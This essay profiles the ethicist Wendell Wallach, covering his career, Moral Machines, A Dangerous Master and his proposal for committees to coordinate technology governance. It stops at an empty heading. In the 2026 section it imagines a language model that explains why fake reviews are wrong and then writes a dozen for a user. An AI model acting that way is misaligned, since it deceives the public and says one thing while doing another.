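# Wendell Wallach: from computer consulting to the ethics and governance of technology

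## Who is Wendell Wallach, and what did he do before he turned to ethics?

Wendell Wallach, born in Torrington, Connecticut, in 1946, is an American ethicist who writes about artificial intelligence and other new technologies and how societies might govern them. He came to Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics in his fifties, after running two computer consulting companies. None of his biographies lists a doctorate.

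People read Wallach mainly for two books. *Moral Machines* (2009), written with the philosopher Colin Allen, was an early book on whether computers can make moral decisions. *A Dangerous Master* (2015) introduces general readers to powerful technologies and how to keep control of them. In its profile *Wendell Wallach, Senior Advisor*, the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute he has advised, credits *Moral Machines* with mapping a new field, now usually called machine ethics.

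Machine ethics is the study of whether and how people can build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. The older field of computer ethics dealt with the conduct of the people who make and use computers. G. Trajkovski made this distinction in a review for the library journal *Choice*, which Wallach and Allen reprinted on their blog, also called Moral Machines (2009). Wallach gave an example of the difficulty of building such machines in a podcast interview with his colleague Anja Kaspersen, the Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021). A robot that follows the novelist Isaac Asimov's rule that it must never let a human come to harm might see a battlefield surgeon bend over a soldier with a knife, and it would need to tell surgery from an attack before it could apply the rule.

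Two more terms recur in his later work. Emerging technologies are new technologies with large but uncertain effects, such as AI, synthetic biology (the redesign of living organisms) and neurotechnology (devices that read or alter the activity of the nervous system). Soft law consists of standards, codes and guidelines that set expectations but that governments do not directly enforce. For example, a manufacturer that ignores an engineering society's safety standard for robots breaks no statute, although customers or insurers may still insist that it comply.

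The table outlines his working life. Most of the earlier dates come from *Wendell Wallach*, an online encyclopaedia entry, and the Carnegie dates come from a podcast guest biography, also titled *Wendell Wallach*.

| Years | Work |
|---|---|
| 1968–1971 | BA, Wesleyan University (1968); master's in education, Harvard (1971) |
| 1970s | Time in India; informal "spiritual mentor"; *Silent Learning* (1978) |
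| 1980s–2001 | Founder and president of Farpoint Solutions and Omnia Consulting |
| 2004–2005 | Teaches robot ethics at Yale; becomes chair of its technology and ethics study group |
| 2009 | *Moral Machines*, with Colin Allen |
| 2015 | *A Dangerous Master*; senior advisor to the Hastings Center |
| 2020–2024 | Fellow of the Carnegie Council; co-directs its AI and Equality Initiative |
| 2024–2026 | New edition of *A Dangerous Master* (2024); emeritus posts, talks and interviews |

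### Protest, Harvard and India

Wallach's father was a physician who loved the history of science and wanted his three children to become scientists, but none of them did. Wallach considered astronomy for a time, and the genetics of the mid-1960s fascinated him, but he told Kaspersen that the civil rights and anti-war movements drew him from science to social science. He said he studied social science in graduate school, which loosely describes his master's degree in education. He also attended Harvard Divinity School, but no biography records a degree from there.

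According to a recent revision of the encyclopaedia entry, Wallach travelled to Alabama as a Wesleyan student to join the march from Selma to Montgomery, was arrested with other demonstrators, and spent a week on hunger strike in Kilby State Prison. The copy of the entry that circulated in March 2026 does not include this story, and its date is muddled. The revision cites a report by James Katz in the student newspaper, the *Wesleyan Argus*, headlined "Three Frosh Jailed in Alabama", and dates the report 19 March 1963.

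That year cannot be right, because in March 1963 Wallach was 16 and had not started at Wesleyan, and the Selma march was two years away. Nearly everything fits if the year was 1965. A student who graduated in 1968 after the usual four years would have been a freshman that spring, and the headline is about freshmen. *Help Urgently Needed in Alabama*, a memorandum of 24 March 1965 by two civil rights organisers, Dombrowski and Braden (1965), reports that on Thursday 18 March police in Montgomery arrested students who were picketing the State Capitol in support of the Selma protest. About 300 went to the city jail and to Kilby, where they began to fast at once, and between 150 and 200 were still in custody six days later.

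A story in the *Argus* on 19 March 1965 would have run the day after those arrests, which is quick for a college paper but possible. Neither the memorandum nor the Wesleyan alumni magazine's account of the period names Wallach. That account, Smith's *Freedom Riders Recall*, describes how Ron Young and five other students drove through the night to Selma after state troopers attacked marchers there on 7 March 1965, but it does not name the five. Still, the arrest very probably happened in March 1965, and "1963" is probably a slip in the citation. If Wallach was among the pickets of 18 March and fasted for a week, he was in prison when the march he had come to Alabama for left Selma on 21 March, and he would have missed most of it.

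Wallach's part in the anti-war movement is much less well documented. He mentions it and his biographers repeat it, but nobody gives a place, a date or an organisation.

After Harvard he went to India, where he took up questions about meditation and how thinking works. In 2021 he said he had been meditating for 50 years, which means he began in about 1971. During the 1970s, by his own account, he became "a little bit of a spiritual mentor" to people with similar interests because he seemed slightly more experienced than they were. He named no teacher, school or tradition when he told Kaspersen this, and the role sounds like an informal one among friends and seekers.

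Wallach said the strongest bias of his upbringing was a belief that his family belonged to a cultural elite, and he carried it into meditation. He wanted to be special, if not through miraculous powers then at least by getting enlightened, "whatever that meant", and it took him years to see that the word covered many different things. He draws few connections between his early life and his later views on technology, but this is one of them. When experts tell the public that it could never understand their algorithms, he hears the same claim to special standing that he once made for himself, and he thinks it is dangerous for a society to depend on systems that only such experts understand.

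In 1978 he published *Silent Learning: The Undistracted Mind* with Journey Publications, of Woodstock, New York. Institutions' short biographies of him leave the book out. In the encyclopaedia entry, it is his first book and *A Dangerous Master*, published 37 years later, is his second, even though *Moral Machines* came out between them. The entry's own citation gives the 1978 title as simply *The Undistracted Mind*. That phrase is close to the way Wallach talked in 2021 about thinking as a distraction from one's surroundings, but a title is weak evidence that he held the whole of that later view in 1978.

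### First-person cognitive science

Wallach calls what he was doing in those years "first-person cognitive science", and he explains the term by starting with the psychology he met at college. The subject was dominated by behaviourism, which he traced to John Watson in the 1920s and later to B. F. Skinner. Behaviourists study the stimulus an organism receives and the response it gives, and treat the mind as a black box that science cannot study. Cognitive scientists then began to build and test theories of what happens inside it, in memory, attention or reasoning, but they work in the third person, with one person measuring another.

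In the first-person version, meditators study their own minds, watching thoughts, feelings and states of mind as they come and trying to work out how they affect one another. Wallach said in the Carnegie Council interview that the goal is at least some understanding of one's own mental processes, and possibly mastery of them. He therefore disagrees with the behaviourists about whether the inside of the mind can be studied at all, and with most cognitive scientists about who can study it.

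He believes his main discovery this way was that thinking and perceiving compete. The more closely people follow a train of thought, the less they notice of the world outside, and their awareness of it returns as the thinking subsides. He also observed, as he said many meditators did early on, that people cannot force the mind to be quiet by repressing thoughts. Stillness comes as a by-product of paying attention to what the thoughts are doing. Much later, he used these observations as the basis for a view about right action, which he calls the silent ethic.

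He illustrates it with a night when he was 14. After a basketball game at a hilltop high school ten miles from home, he found that everyone had left and his mother was not coming to pick him up. He panicked. Then it occurred to him, as if from nowhere, that the panic was changing nothing, and he felt a deep quiet. He walked down the hill, saw lights in a small textile factory across the road, knocked, and phoned home. He forgot the incident for a long time, but in his seventies he came to think it might have been the first time he was aware of himself from the outside.

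The story works well as an illustration, but it is weak evidence, since he recalled it about 60 years later and in light of a theory he already held. Wallach partly conceded this just before telling it, when he warned Kaspersen that people looking back on their lives tend to stress the dramatic moments, though day-to-day activities may have mattered more.

The behaviourists also had a reason for rejecting introspection. Around 1900, several laboratories trained observers to report on their own minds, but nobody could settle the disputes that followed, because no second observer could check what the first one reported. Wallach's project has the same problem. In 2021 he offered no procedure for deciding between an experienced meditator who finds that thought crowds out perception and another who finds that it doesn't.

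How much that matters depends on the project's purpose. A science needs outside checks, but one person can learn his own habits of mind without them, and "at least a degree of understanding" is a modest hope. Wallach credits the interest in quiet states of mind with giving rise to sports psychology and to research on "flow", the absorbed state in which people do something difficult without strain. But psychologists made flow a subject of research by collecting and comparing reports from many people, a step back towards the third-person methods he was contrasting with his own.

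Wallach has found at least one present-day use for the idea. He considers self-understanding an undervalued form of intelligence. Social media companies use algorithms that learn which "buttons" to push to hold a person's attention, and he said he would like to know what his own buttons were. A user who could see what the algorithm had learned might notice the manipulation as it happened, or be more careful about sharing personal information.

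### Farpoint Solutions and Omnia Consulting

Wallach moved from meditation into business at some point in the 1980s. He founded two computer consulting companies, Farpoint Solutions and Omnia Consulting, and ran them as president through the 1990s. According to his biographies, their clients included PepsiCo International, United Aircraft and the State of Connecticut.

Kaspersen placed the companies in the early years of personal computing. IBM brought out its Personal Computer in 1981, and many offices that bought one had nobody on staff who could program it or connect it to anything else. Small consultancies chose machines for these offices, wrote or adapted software for accounts and records, trained employees and later connected the separate computers into networks. The biographies give no founding dates, staff numbers or project descriptions for Farpoint and Omnia, so it is unclear whether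 they did all of this work or only some of it.

The published accounts of Wallach's companies come from very few independent sources. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Wendell Wallach* is probably the oldest short biography, since it still lists a book on machine morality as forthcoming from MIT Press, and Oxford University Press published *Moral Machines* in 2009. The biography names both firms and all three clients. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, printed nearly the same paragraph in a biography written after 2015. The Carnegie Council's *Wendell Wallach* keeps the sentence about the two companies but leaves out the clients. Organisations usually ask their speakers and fellows to send in a biography, so Wallach himself is the most likely author of the paragraph. That is no reason to doubt it, but the three biographies amount to one source.

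The biography mentions United Aircraft, a large Connecticut manufacturer that changed its name to United Technologies in 1975, some years before Wallach is supposed to have started consulting. Most likely people in Connecticut kept using the old name and the biography does too, though some of the work may have been done earlier than the usual dates allow. The encyclopaedia entry gives the first firm as Farpoint Solutions LLC. Most American states did not recognise limited liability companies until the 1990s, so Farpoint either dates from the second half of his business career or changed its legal form later.

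The only independent account of any length is "Almost Human", a profile in Wesleyan's alumni magazine. Wallach and Allen announced it on the Moral Machines blog in April 2009 as the cover story of the spring issue. The encyclopaedia entry cites it for Wallach's two degrees, his stay in India, his companies, their clients and how he left the companies.

The entry has given two accounts of how Wallach left his companies. In the March 2026 copy, he "sold his interests in both companies in 2001". In a later revision, which cites the same profile, he turned over his interest in both to partners and employees that year. Both could be true, because he could have sold to his colleagues, but the first suggests a businessman cashing out and the second a founder passing the work on. The year is the only firm detail, since neither version gives a price or names a buyer.

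When Kaspersen invited Wallach to trace his interests back to their roots, he talked about his father, the protest movements, meditation and the night on the hill. She had mentioned his companies in her introduction, but he did not take up the subject. He may think that two decades of installing computers for corporations and a state government taught him how organisations come to depend on machines they do not understand, and that his later books grew out of this, but he did not make that connection in his answer. He said he had been in the ethics of emerging technologies for "at least two decades". Two decades before 2021 was the year he gave up the firms.

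## How did he come to Yale, and what did he and Colin Allen argue about moral machines?

Wallach gave up his consulting companies in 2001, and by 2004 he was teaching at Yale. His biographies do not say who invited him. In 2004 and 2005 he taught undergraduate seminars on robot ethics, and the Lifeboat Foundation credits him with designing the "first course anywhere" on machine ethics. Wallach probably supplied that claim himself, but it is plausible because his seminars began before AAAI, a society of AI researchers, held a symposium on machine ethics in the autumn of 2005. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) traces the field's philosophical foundations to that symposium.

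Wallach chaired the working research group on technology and ethics, one of several at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. According to a biographical note in *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006), he also led a seminar series for bioethics interns at the time, coordinated programmes on the dialogue between science and religion, and sat on groups studying neuroethics and the legal problems of new technologies. By January 2011, when the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies made him a fellow (IEET, 2011), he had joined groups on animal ethics, end-of-life issues and post-traumatic stress.

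Sources conflict on the dates of his chairmanship. The encyclopaedia entry says he became chair in 2005, and a staff-directory page, *Wendell Wallach*, says 2004. The Stavros Niarchos Foundation's biography, also titled *Wendell Wallach*, says he chaired the group for twelve years and stepped down in 2019, which would mean he started in 2007, but the 2006 note calls him chair. If he started in 2004 or 2005 and left in 2019, he served fourteen or fifteen years. Perhaps "twelve years" was right when he first wrote it, and someone added the 2019 departure without changing the number.

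Wallach was never a professor at Yale. The 2006 note lists him as a lecturer and project coordinator, a 2009 byline as a lecturer and consultant, and IEET as a "consultant, ethicist, and scholar". When Union College advertised a talk by him in 2008, it described him as an "educator, artificial intelligence researcher". The Lifeboat page has "Professor" in its heading but "lecturer" in its text. Santa Clara University made him a visiting professor in 2018, but the post was temporary. His highest recorded degree is a master's, so the title "Dr." is also wrong.

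### Colin Allen, Iva Smit and the early papers

Colin Allen began working on moral machines before Wallach did. He is a philosopher of science and of mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition and had taken postgraduate courses in AI. Allen (2010) recalled in an interview, *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, that a leading AI researcher had listed topics where philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically. An AI journal had just invited Allen to write something. Because he was, in his words, "not an ethicist", he recruited a colleague who was, Gary Varner.

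They published the article with Jason Zinser in 2000, as "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent". An artificial moral agent is a computer system or robot designed to make morally significant choices. Poulsen and his co-authors credit Wallach and Allen with coining the term in 2009, but it is in the title of the 2000 article. In that article, Wallach, Allen and Zinser asked whether a computer could actually carry out the calculations required by an ethical theory such as Immanuel Kant's or Jeremy Bentham's.

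Allen, Varner and Zinser also considered a "Moral Turing Test". In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. In their version, the judge would instead read paired descriptions of real actions by a human and a machine, with every clue to identity removed. The machine would fail if the judge identified it more often than chance would predict. They saw that this standard might be too low, since people often behave badly. A machine could also fail by behaving noticeably better than people do.

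Iva Smit, an independent consultant with a doctorate in organisational and health psychology from Utrecht, designed AI-based decision and simulation systems and helped multinational companies use them. Like Wallach, she had made her living putting computers into organisations, whereas Allen, their co-author on the early papers, was an academic philosopher. She and Wallach were working together by 2004, when they and G. Lasker edited the proceedings of a workshop in Baden-Baden. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) cites the volume.

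*Artificial morality* aims to design agents that act "as if they are moral agents". The "as if" let the three of them set aside whether a machine can have a mind, which they disagreed about. *Why Machine Ethics?* followed in 2006, and *Machine morality* (Wallach, Allen and Smit) in 2008. The 2008 paper grew out of a talk at a 2005 workshop in Stresa, Italy. These papers already contain most of the book's main distinctions.

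### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

In *Moral machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) call the software that controls autonomous systems "ethically blind" because no moral reasoning enters into its decisions. Allen encountered a mild example after driving from Texas to California without using one of his credit cards. When he tried to buy fuel with it near the Pacific coast, the company's computer refused it as suspicious, and a person removed the block after he phoned. Allen and colleagues remark that nobody would be so relaxed if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

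The book places machines on two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Autonomy is how much a machine does without human oversight and how many options it has. Ethical sensitivity is how well it can detect the morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them. A driverless train has some autonomy and no ethical sensitivity, while a program that only advises a hospital's ethics committee might have some sensitivity but no autonomy.

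A machine low on both scales can have operational morality. Its designers foresee the situations it will meet and choose the right response to each in advance, so it follows their values or their employer's. That works in a closed setting with few options. In the Carnegie Council interview, Wallach gave the self-driving car as an example of a machine for which this is no longer enough, since nobody can list everything a car will meet on the road. Such a machine needs functional morality, the ability to assess for itself the moral aspects of situations its designers did not foresee. Full moral agency, the kind people have, is higher on both scales. Allen said the boundaries between these categories were not meant to be "hard and fast", and he left open whether machines could ever reach full moral agency.

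### Rules, learning and virtues

Philosophers who want to give a machine functional morality tend to begin with a top-down approach, in which designers choose a moral theory or set of rules and build the machine to apply it. The advantages are that the machine's moral principles are explicit and anyone can use the rules to explain what it did.

One problem is the amount of computation. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest good for the greatest number. Wallach points out in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that a computer applying this principle would need extensive knowledge of the world, of human psychology and of the effects of each action. Those effects have further effects, and there is no obvious point at which to stop calculating them. A machine that has half a second to act cannot finish the calculation, and it has no simple way to determine which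 parts it can safely skip.

Rules also conflict. Asimov's three laws require a robot not to let humans come to harm, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. The ranking resolves conflicts between two laws, but not between contradictory orders from two people, because both orders fall under the same law. Engineers could treat rules as soft constraints, but then they need another rule for when to allow exceptions.

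People cannot complete the utilitarian calculation either, yet some of them still behave well. Allen and colleagues therefore ask how a theory that no computer can follow could be enough to guide a human being. They do not answer the question. The theories may be good for judging decisions afterwards but bad for making them, which is close to the view Allen took in 2010.

In a bottom-up approach, designers let the machine acquire moral behaviour through learning or simulated evolution. The machine tries things out and the designers reward what they approve of, much as parents do with a child. Nobody has to define goodness in advance, and the machine can pick up distinctions its designers could not put into words. But the learning algorithms of 2009 fell far short of what very young children do. Allen and colleagues' more lasting worry was that this process is unreliable even with children.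 Many people with a decent upbringing turn out badly, and it is hard to see why machines would do better. Learned behaviour is also harder to inspect than a rule.

Wallach and Allen concluded that any way forward would have to combine the two approaches. In the book's eighth chapter, *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009), they look for the combination in virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle. Virtue ethicists ask what sort of character a good agent has. A virtue such as honesty belongs to both approaches because people can describe it and hold each other to the description, but they become honest mostly through practice. Allen added that the two processes run at different speeds. In the moment, an agent mostly reacts from trained dispositions because it has no time for anything else. Afterwards, it can check the reaction against its principles and adjust the disposition.

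This is a reasonable picture of how people work, but to design a machine from it, an engineer would also need to know how strongly a principle should correct a habit and what should happen when two virtues, such as honesty and kindness, conflict.

In the book, Wallach and Allen also argue that a moral machine needs more than reasoning, however it acquires that reasoning. Human moral judgment also draws on what they call suprarational faculties: emotion, consciousness, having a body in a physical and social world, and understanding what other people think. Wallach told the Carnegie Council that moral philosophers seldom discussed these faculties because all humans have them, but that anyone building a machine has to decide which ones to include. For example, a robot has to be able to detect when its action makes someone angry or sad, because that reaction is evidence that it should reconsider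 the action. Allen also saw a danger that a robot that looks sad when its owner is sad, as the MIT robot Kismet could, may lead the owner to believe it feels empathy when it doesn't.

### The surgeon on the battlefield

Wallach gave the example of a robot that sees a surgeon with a knife bend over a soldier. He used it only to argue against Asimov's laws, but it is just as useful for comparing the other approaches.

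Suppose first that the designers rely on operational morality. They foresee field hospitals and program the robot never to interfere inside a marked medical tent. This works in the tent, but the rule doesn't cover a surgeon who has to operate in a ditch.

A top-down robot that follows Asimov's rule against harm and counts every cut as harm would drag the surgeon away, and the soldier may die. The designers can add an exception for surgeons, but then the robot has to recognise a surgeon, and an enemy can wear a medic's armband. Before the knife comes down, a utilitarian robot would have to estimate the chance that this is an attack and the soldier's prospects with and without the operation.

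Designers who work bottom-up would instead train the robot on thousands of scenes that people had labelled as surgery or assault. It would probably learn to look for drapes, gloves, assistants and a patient who is lying still. It might do very well in an ordinary field hospital. But in the ditch, where one muddy medic with a pocket knife is holding down a screaming man, nearly every cue it has learned would suggest an assault. If it did attack the medic, its designers might struggle to find out why.

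A hybrid robot would have both the trained eye and a stated commitment to protect the wounded, which would give it a reason to doubt its first impression when a mistake would be fatal. It could call out or move to where it could see the wound. The suprarational faculties matter most here. People in the same situation look at the medic's face, hear the tone of voice and guess what the medic is trying to do. Most of them would get it right in a second or two without applying any moral theory. A robot that could not read intentions would have trouble under any of the three designs, so the difficulty in Wallach's example lies more in understanding the scene than in ethics.

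### The LIDA model

*Moral Machines* does not contain a working design, but Wallach and Allen moved towards one with Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis. Franklin's earlier program, IDA, found new postings for US Navy sailors at the end of a tour of duty. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010) describe how IDA's successor, LIDA, might handle a moral problem. They wanted to show that an agent can make many moral decisions with the same machinery it uses for every other choice, without a special moral module.

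Franklin based LIDA on global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of what consciousness does. LIDA runs in cycles of about 300 milliseconds, which overlap so that five to ten can occur in a second. In each cycle the agent takes in sensory data, adds relevant memories and assembles a model of its situation. Parts of that model compete for attention, and the agent broadcasts the winner to the rest of the system. The broadcast calls up templates for possible actions, each with a record of how well it has worked in similar circumstances. The agent then picks one, though harder decisions take many cycles.

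Values enter LIDA's decisions mainly through feelings. LIDA represents each feeling as a node in its perceptual memory, with a positive or negative charge that varies in strength. These charges help determine what gets attention and which action the agent prefers. On the battlefield, a LIDA robot's first cycle might pick out the knife, with a strong negative charge, and call up the template for stepping in. A few cycles later, the bandages and the medic's armband might get attention instead. The soldier's life could depend on what makes the robot wait for those later cycles, and when to start and stop deliberating is one of the questions the paper tries to answer.

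Wallach and colleagues acknowledged that Franklin's group had some parts of LIDA running and had only designed others, and that nobody could say whether a complete LIDA would show moral judgment until one was built and tested. In *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) then asked whether a machine would need to be conscious to make appropriate decisions in morally charged situations.

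### Should anyone build such machines?

The best-known attack on the project is van Wynsberghe and Robbins's *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018, in print 2019). They examined the reasons people had given for building moral machines, found none of them convincing, and called for a moratorium on the commercial sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. They did not try to prove that moral machines are impossible.

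They criticize several of Wallach's own statements, including his prediction that robots able to make moral decisions "will become a technological necessity". They reply that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role in it. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack, but the operator decides what to do. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody thinks it needs to be taught ethics. The usual way to stop machines from hurting people is to add safety features, such as the guard on a lawnmower. They think that calling a robot "moral" instead of "safe" adds only the false suggestion that it cares.

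The argument for functional morality is that complex machines in open settings will do things their designers cannot predict. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people can restrict the setting. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, could not predict its next move either, but this was harmless because it could only place stones on a board.

This is their strongest point, and Wallach and his co-authors had partly conceded it in 2006, when they wrote that if artificial moral agents proved to have clear limits, people should rely less on autonomous systems and intervene more. The remaining disagreement is over whether companies and armies will accept that restriction. Wallach and Allen assumed they would not, and so far they have mostly been right. This makes it more urgent to give machines some moral competence, though it does not show that anyone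 can.

The reply by Poulsen and colleagues has eight authors, who answer separately and often contradict one another. Susan and Michael Anderson, who were building a care robot for elderly people, say that autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically are inevitable, and they would keep humans in charge wherever people disagree about what is right. Erica Neely calls preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building moral machines. Alan Winfield, who has built simple ethical robots, doubts that using them in the real world is wise. He and a colleague made one of them aggressive by changing less than one line of code.

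All eight agree that the research is worthwhile, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins had asked for a halt to sales, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The reply also omits complexity from its list of disputed reasons, although Wallach and Allen relied on it most.

### The scheme in 2026

In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) wrote that the prospect of machines that could follow moral principles, let alone understand them, seemed "as remote today as the word 'robot' is old". Fifteen years later, companies use something like the hybrid approach to train language models that can discuss a moral problem at length. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) had already connected the top-down and bottom-up distinction with the problem of giving AI systems human values. Developers work bottom-up when they train a model on enormous amounts of text and then reward the behaviour they want.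 They also work top-down by writing principles, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Nobody can foresee every request, so the model has to apply the principles to cases the document does not describe, which is close to what Wallach and Allen meant by functional morality.

A hybrid of this kind could still fall short, because training that rewards good answers about ethics does not guarantee good conduct during a task. A model might explain, when asked, why it is wrong to invent customer reviews, and then invent a dozen when a user asks it to promote a shop.

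Wallach and Allen expected recognising moral features to be a large part of the difficulty, and this imagined model can recognise them. It lacks the settled disposition to act on what it recognises, the part of a virtue that Aristotle thought came only with practice. A judge who talked to the model about ethics might well pass it. Under the Moral Turing Test of 2000, the judge would instead read a description of the invented reviews.

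## Why did he turn to the governance of technology, and what did he and Gary Marchant propose?

In a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview with Lucas Perry, *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach*, Wallach said that bioethics, machine ethics and governance had all been part of his work from the start and that only the emphasis had changed. He had left his companies because he wanted to write books. He was then invited to the first meeting of a Yale working group on technology and ethics, started by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a colleague, Bonnie Kaplan. Bostrom left about a year later, Kaplan had an accident a year after that, and Wallach became chair.

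After *Moral Machines*, he noticed how few people understood the effects of emerging technologies as a whole. A specialist in biotechnology might know almost nothing about AI, or about geoengineering, the use of technology to counter climate change. So he decided to write a primer.

He also saw a practical link between the two projects. Wallach (2013) predicted in *Engineering for Responsibility*, his slides for a conference in Phoenix, that ethically sensitive robots would find new markets, while those that failed to accommodate human laws and values would provoke demands for regulation. Engineers were making little progress on ethically sensitive robots. When Perry asked him in 2019 for working examples of machine ethics, he answered, "There really isn't much."

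### A Dangerous Master

The primer came out in June 2015 as *A Dangerous Master: How to Keep Technology from Slipping Beyond Our Control*. The title comes from Christian Lous Lange, a Norwegian peace activist of the 1920s, who called technology a good servant but a dangerous master. At the launch, Wallach predicted that social disruptions, economic and public health crises, environmental damage and personal tragedies made possible by new technologies would "increase dramatically over the next 20 years" (Carnegie Council transcript, *A Dangerous Master*, 2015).

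One of his reasons was that people increasingly rely on complex systems they do not understand. Such systems can fail through incompetence, bad design or neglect of unlikely events. They can also fail when nobody has done anything wrong, and the sociologist Charles Perrow called failures of this kind "normal accidents". Wallach's example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where three components failed at once. Engineers had planned for each failure but not for that combination, and they could not have checked every possible combination.

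Wallach said he hoped the prediction would prompt people to prove him wrong. That makes it hard to test, because if disasters don't become more common by 2035, the warnings may have worked. He also gave no baseline or way of counting disasters.

His other main reason was the pacing problem, the gap that opens when technology changes faster than law and ethical oversight. He thought the gap had always existed but was widening. He compared the many new inventions to a storm, because showers help flowers grow but an incessant downpour destroys them. In 2021 he told the Carnegie Council that nobody controlled the path of the "technological juggernaut."

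The pacing problem worsens a difficulty that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to control early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. Wallach rejected the choice between acting early and acting late as too simple. He argued that every technology passes through inflection points, periods when a small change can lead to a very different outcome. One of his examples was the US Supreme Court's 2013 decision that companies could not patent human genes as they occur in nature.

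As another example, Wallach said health authorities had used the bird flu and swine flu scares to build up their defences, and had significantly lowered the chance of another pandemic like that of 1918. Less than five years later, COVID-19 showed that those defences were still far from complete. Inflection points are also much easier to recognise afterwards, and he offered no reliable way to spot one in time.

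He wanted people to use these openings to keep the adoption of technology at a "humanly manageable pace". A reviewer for the Wilson Center (2016) explained this as a pace that still lets individuals, institutions and governments make informed decisions. The standard is attractive but doesn't specify a speed. A hospital might need a year to judge a new diagnostic program, while a legislature might need five.

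Wallach meant the book to give ordinary readers the confidence to join the debate. Many gave up after a few chapters because, as he admitted in 2021, he had "scared the bejesus out of them". This was a failure for a primer, since those readers never reached the proposals in the final chapter.

Sentient Publications reissued *A Dangerous Master* in 2024 with its chapters unchanged and a new preface. In the preface, Wallach (2024) brings up ChatGPT and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which had produced a treatment for sickle cell disease costing more than $2 million per patient. He concedes that clean energy became cheap much faster than he had forecast, and that he had not fully covered the rise of digital wealth and the power of the people who own the largest technology companies. In the Carnegie Council interview *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity* (2024), he said he would now add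 chapters because he had not written enough about the relationship between technology and power.

### The governance coordination committee

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, directs its Center for Law, Science and Innovation. He and Wallach had complained to each other about the pacing problem for years. Wallach said in 2019 that one day, over coffee, they asked themselves what they would propose if they had any influence.

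They presented their answer at a workshop in March 2012 and at the Phoenix conference in May 2013. Wallach and Marchant's conference abstract, in *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, proposes a coordinating committee for each emerging technology and suggests trying the idea on robotics or synthetic biology. The fullest version is *Coordinating Technology Governance* (2015), an article in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. Wallach also edited the eight-volume *Library of Essays on the Ethics of Emerging Technologies*, including its volume on law and governance, which he edited with Marchant.

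Marchant and Wallach begin with the limits of government agencies. In the past, one agency and a fairly small group of companies and campaigners could usually deal with a problem such as asbestos. Emerging technologies spread across many industries and raise questions about privacy, fairness and human enhancement that health and environmental laws were not written to answer. Agencies are also getting slower. In their 2013 slides, they add a political reason, which is that legislators put off new rules until a disaster forces them to act, and then write rules for that disaster.

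Other organisations do step in, but they hinder one another. In the United States and Europe, more than a dozen significant soft-law programmes covered nanotechnology (engineering materials at a scale of billionths of a metre), and nobody coordinated them.

A governance coordination committee would work like the conductor of an orchestra. Its staff would keep track of one technology and everyone who oversees it, look for gaps and contradictions, and bring the parties together to deal with them, without taking over any agency's powers. They would also publish reports to help journalists and the public tell real dangers from speculation. Wallach and Marchant compared technology to an economy, which can stagnate as well as overheat, so the committee could also press for faster development, for example by getting companies to share patents that were blocking research.

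Wallach and Marchant wanted a respected leader, perhaps someone retired from industry, government, the military or a university. In his book Wallach calls such people "accomplished elders". A steering committee would include officials, companies, campaign groups, scientists and concerned citizens.

The committee would have no legal powers, so it would depend on its reputation. Marchant and Wallach acknowledged that it would need credibility to gain influence and influence to gain credibility. They thought funding was probably the hardest question. They considered legislation, a private foundation, or a mixture like that of the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry jointly fund. They advised against relying on industry alone. The International Council on Nanotechnology, the closest precedent they found, charged its industry members $50,000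 a year, and some campaign groups stayed away as a result.

That council had closed by 2015, and so had two other bodies they cited as models, the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies. The two projects lasted about six years each. A committee meant to follow a technology from the laboratory to widespread use would need to last much longer.

The committee would have to look first for solutions in soft law and ask for legislation only if nothing else would work. Anyone can propose a code of conduct, and people can drop it when the technology changes, whereas repealing a statute takes years. Trying soft law first also gives the committee a bargaining tool, since it can tell an industry that it will otherwise recommend legislation, which will be more bureaucratic than anything the industry designs for itself.

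### How it might have handled drones

Marchant and Wallach use drones to illustrate what a committee might do, and mention a small one that crashed on the White House lawn early in 2015. The committee's staff would first list who was already responsible for what. The Federal Aviation Administration handles air safety, but its work would not settle questions about privacy, surveillance or who should pay for oversight. The committee would then consult manufacturers, legislators and advocacy groups.

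The 2015 article does not take the example much further, but Wallach said a committee should try its remedies in a particular order, which suggests how the example might continue. The committee would begin with technical fixes, such as software that keeps a drone out of restricted airspace. That could prevent another crash at the White House but would not stop someone from filming a neighbour's garden. To address filming, the committee might ask manufacturers and commercial operators to agree on a code for the use of cameras, and insurers to cover only operators who follow it.

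None of this would affect a hobbyist who builds a drone from parts and buys no insurance. If enough people did so, the committee would have to go to the legislature after all. Marchant and Wallach thought legislators would be more receptive to a body that had tried everything else first. They may have been right, but by then thousands of drones would be in the air, and the committee would face Collingridge's problem.

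### Going international

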